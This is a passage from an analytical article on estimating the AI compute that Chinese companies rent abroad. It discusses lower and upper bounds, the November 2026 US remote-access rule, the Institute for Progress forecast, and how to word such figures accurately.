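|---|---|---|
| Were Chinese companies renting at least 5,000 H100e? | Floor | Yes, documented deals came to about 10,000 |
| Were they renting less than 10 million? | Ceiling | Yes, if King's limit of 9 million holds |
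| Were they renting more than 1 million? | Distribution | About an even chance, by ChinaTalk's median of 1,026,000 |

Budgeting also requires a distribution. Suppose an agency's costs rise in proportion to the number of smuggled chips it has to trace. Its expected cost depends on the mean, which for Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is roughly 750,000 H100e if the distribution is lognormal, compared with a median of 660,000. If having too few staff costs three times as much as having too many, the agency should staff for the 75th percentile, about 940,000. If it staffed only for the reported 282,000, it would have too few staff in about 95 percent of cases.

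Policy arguments often rest on a single ratio. Parrack argues that the United States, with nine times as much compute as China, has a large enough lead to pace its AI development, which could mean slowing it down. Pilz and Khan put the ratio for leading developers at 10 to 1, with a range of 6 to 18. If that is an 80 percent interval, like their others, there is roughly a 30 percent chance that the ratio is below 8. That chance matters a great deal if the argument fails below 8 to 1, but hardly at all if it still holds at 4 to 1. Anyone who bases a recommendation on a ratio should publish the value at which the recommendation would change.

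### The November 2026 rule

The US rule on remote access illustrates both kinds of question. Morrison Foerster explains that exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies that are based in China or have an ultimate parent there. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s.

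A lower bound is enough to show that a data centre is above the threshold. INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia, at 5,200 H100e, is about seven times the threshold. Even if the reported number of chips were five times too high, the cluster would still exceed it.

Showing that a data centre is below the threshold is much harder. An inspector would need a complete list of customers and their parent companies, because one unlisted Chinese subsidiary could change the answer. The rule also adds together "linked data centers" that share work as a single system, so the inspector would have to check for links to other sites.

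Neither task requires a national total, but one is essential for judging how much compute the rule will take away from Chinese companies. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, gave no figure in its announcement. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) also noted the omission.

An estimate of the rule's effect would have to start from total rentals and exclude those the rule doesn't cover, such as rentals below the threshold and rentals for some shopping and social media recommendation systems. The exception for recommendation systems could matter a good deal for ByteDance, which runs some of the world's largest.

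The date matters too, because data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. An analyst counting rentals in December 2026 therefore can't assume that they ended when the rule took effect. There are early signs of disruption, however. 정 cites reports that Nvidia told partners to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that the developer Damac, which had supplied Alibaba with Nvidia capacity, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect.

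### The October 2026 forecast

The Institute for Progress published a forecast in October 2026, about a month before the rule. As ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) recounts, it puts the compute available to China at 4.6 million H100e in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. 정 gives the dates as the end of each year and adds that the forecast assumes a continuation of the trends before the rule:

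| | End of 2026 (H100e) | End of 2027 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | 1.0 million | 2.8 million |
| Everything else | 3.6 million | 6.0 million |
| Total | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |

Remote access accounts for 43 percent of the expected growth. If the rule held rentals at 1.0 million and nothing else changed, the total for 2027 would be 7.0 million. If it ended rentals, the total would be 6.0 million, still 30 percent more than a year earlier. If Chinese companies then replaced half of the lost 2.8 million with smuggled or domestic chips, they would have 7.4 million. Quoting 8.8 million as a prediction is a mistake now that the rule exists, but the figure is still useful as a baseline.

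The forecast's total of 3.6 million H100e for 2026 looks plausible. The Chinese ministry's count of compute inside China is on course to reach about 3 million H100e by December, which is 17 percent lower, a fairly small gap for figures this rough.

The figure for remote access is less certain. Pilz and Khan's December projection for the same think tank is at least 50 percent higher, at 1.5 to 1.7 million H100e abroad. Part of the difference may be capacity that Chinese companies own abroad rather than rent.

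A forecast like this needs an interval. ChinaTalk's interval for an earlier total runs from 37 percent below its central estimate to 69 percent above it. The same relative width would give 2.9 to 7.8 million H100e for 2026 and 5.6 to 14.9 million for 2027, before allowing for any uncertainty about growth. These are not the Institute for Progress's own ranges, but they show how much uncertainty a bare "8.8 million" omits. The forecast that compute will nearly double is safer than either total, because a wrong coverage rate would affect both years by about the same proportion.

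### How supporters and critics use the numbers

The Institute for Progress used its forecast to argue for tighter limits on cloud access, smuggling and legal chip sales. Supporters of these limits can also make an argument that doesn't depend on a total. Tan says it is inconsistent to restrict the sale of chips while letting the same customers rent them. A lower bound is enough to support that argument, since at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted US technology through foreign clouds, and some rentals are documented.

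A lower bound is not enough to back up supporters' claim that limits would slow Chinese AI substantially, because the effect depends on how much compute Chinese companies rent and how easily they could replace it. King's upper bound of 9 million H100e is far too high to help.

Critics are right to ask for evidence of scale, because the limits have the same drawbacks however much China rents. Tan writes that Washington could lose future bargaining power and a source of intelligence about Chinese developers, and that foreign data centres might turn to Chinese chips. He also points out that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to fine-tune a frontier model but "orders of magnitude fewer" than it would need to train a new one.

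That is a fair point about the largest models of 2026, but it doesn't make the cluster trivial. At the same efficiency, INF Tech's chips could supply in about 22 days all the chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for training V3. Critics also can't treat the documented deals as the whole market, because the well-documented rentals would come to just 10,000 H100e even if the true total were 2 million.

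The two sides can also draw opposite conclusions from the same wide range. ChinaTalk cites the uncertainty in its total as a reason for the US government to require cloud companies to identify their customers. A critic could reply that numbers this uncertain are a poor reason to restrict a large industry. Both have a point, but the uncertainty is a better argument for collecting data than for restricting cloud rentals or leaving them alone.

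Existing reporting duties cover only part of the market. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) allowed case-by-case approval of H200 exports to China and Macau. According to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must give BIS lists of intended remote users from China and several other countries. That should help with chips sold under these licences, but not with a cluster that a cloud company already runs in Malaysia. The November rule adds a reporting duty for certain exports to US-owned operators in Malaysia and four other countries.

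Congress could go further. 财经's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* reports that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The bill would treat remote access like an export, and if BIS wrote rules under it, cloud companies would have to verify their customers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another Washington think tank, has called for stronger checks on customers' identities and owners. Tan warns that such checks would be expensive for providers and that customers could get around them by using shell companies or splitting their work between clusters.

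Even imperfect reporting would make the estimated range much narrower. If providers reported 800,000 H100e of Chinese rentals, and analysts were confident that this covered 70 to 90 percent of the total, the total would be between about 890,000 and 1.14 million. ChinaTalk's current range is 600,000 to 1.8 million. The new reporting would also raise documented rentals from 44,000 to 800,000 in the first year, and some people would mistake this for a surge in Chinese demand.

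### A reporting template

An estimate of Chinese compute should come with enough detail for a reader to tell what it includes and how it could be wrong. For overseas rentals, the entry could look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Compute outside China that Chinese companies rent |
| Date | Spring 2026 |
| Unit | H100e, from peak dense 8-bit speed |
| Floor | 10,000, or 44,000 with Tencent's contract |
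| Conditions for the floor | INF Tech and ByteDance kept the rentals they had in 2025; for the higher figure, Tencent's chips were running |
| Central estimate | 1,026,000 (ChinaTalk) |
| Interval | 600,000 to 1.8 million, 90 percent |
| Most important guesses | Size of the Johor cluster; multiplier for undiscovered deals |
| Ceiling | 9 million (King), if her deductions aren't too large |

A later edition should also state how much of any change comes from new chips and how much from new information about old ones.

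A writer can give both the lower bound and the central estimate in one sentence: "In the spring of 2026, Chinese companies were renting at least 10,000 H100e abroad and probably about a million, with a 90 percent interval from 600,000 to 1.8 million." A writer with room for only one number should usually give the central estimate, because most readers will assume that any number is the total. The lower bound is the better choice when the question is whether something happens at all.

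"At least" should introduce only a floor. "At least 290,000 H100e were smuggled" is wrong, because 290,000 is the low end of Epoch AI's 90 percent interval and the true number could be lower. Likewise, "up to" should introduce only a ceiling, not the high end of an interval. A share of known systems should be labelled as such. For example, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the United States about 75 percent of total performance and China 15 percent "in our dataset". Without those three words, readers would take the figures for shares of all the world's AI supercomputers.

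### Two claims, reworded

**"46 percent of China's AI compute depends on Nvidia chips"** is the headline of 정's article. The figure is the sum of two Institute for Progress estimates, 24 percent for remote access and 22 percent for smuggled chips, and leaves out the Nvidia chips that China imported legally. ChinaTalk estimates that legal imports, nearly all of them Nvidia chips, add 460,000 H100e, or another 10 percent of the 4.6 million total. A better version would be: "The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies get about 46 percent of their AI compute from smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. With legal imports included, more than half probably comes from US-designed chips."

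**"China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates"** is the headline of a 2026 article in The Star. The article compares an official Chinese total with China's share of the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers, but notes that the two are "not directly comparable". The Top500 includes only machines whose performance has been submitted or published, and ranks them by speed in 64-bit arithmetic, so it does not estimate China's AI compute. A better version would be "China's industry ministry puts the country's AI compute at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025, or about 1.6 million H100e if the figure is 16-bit."
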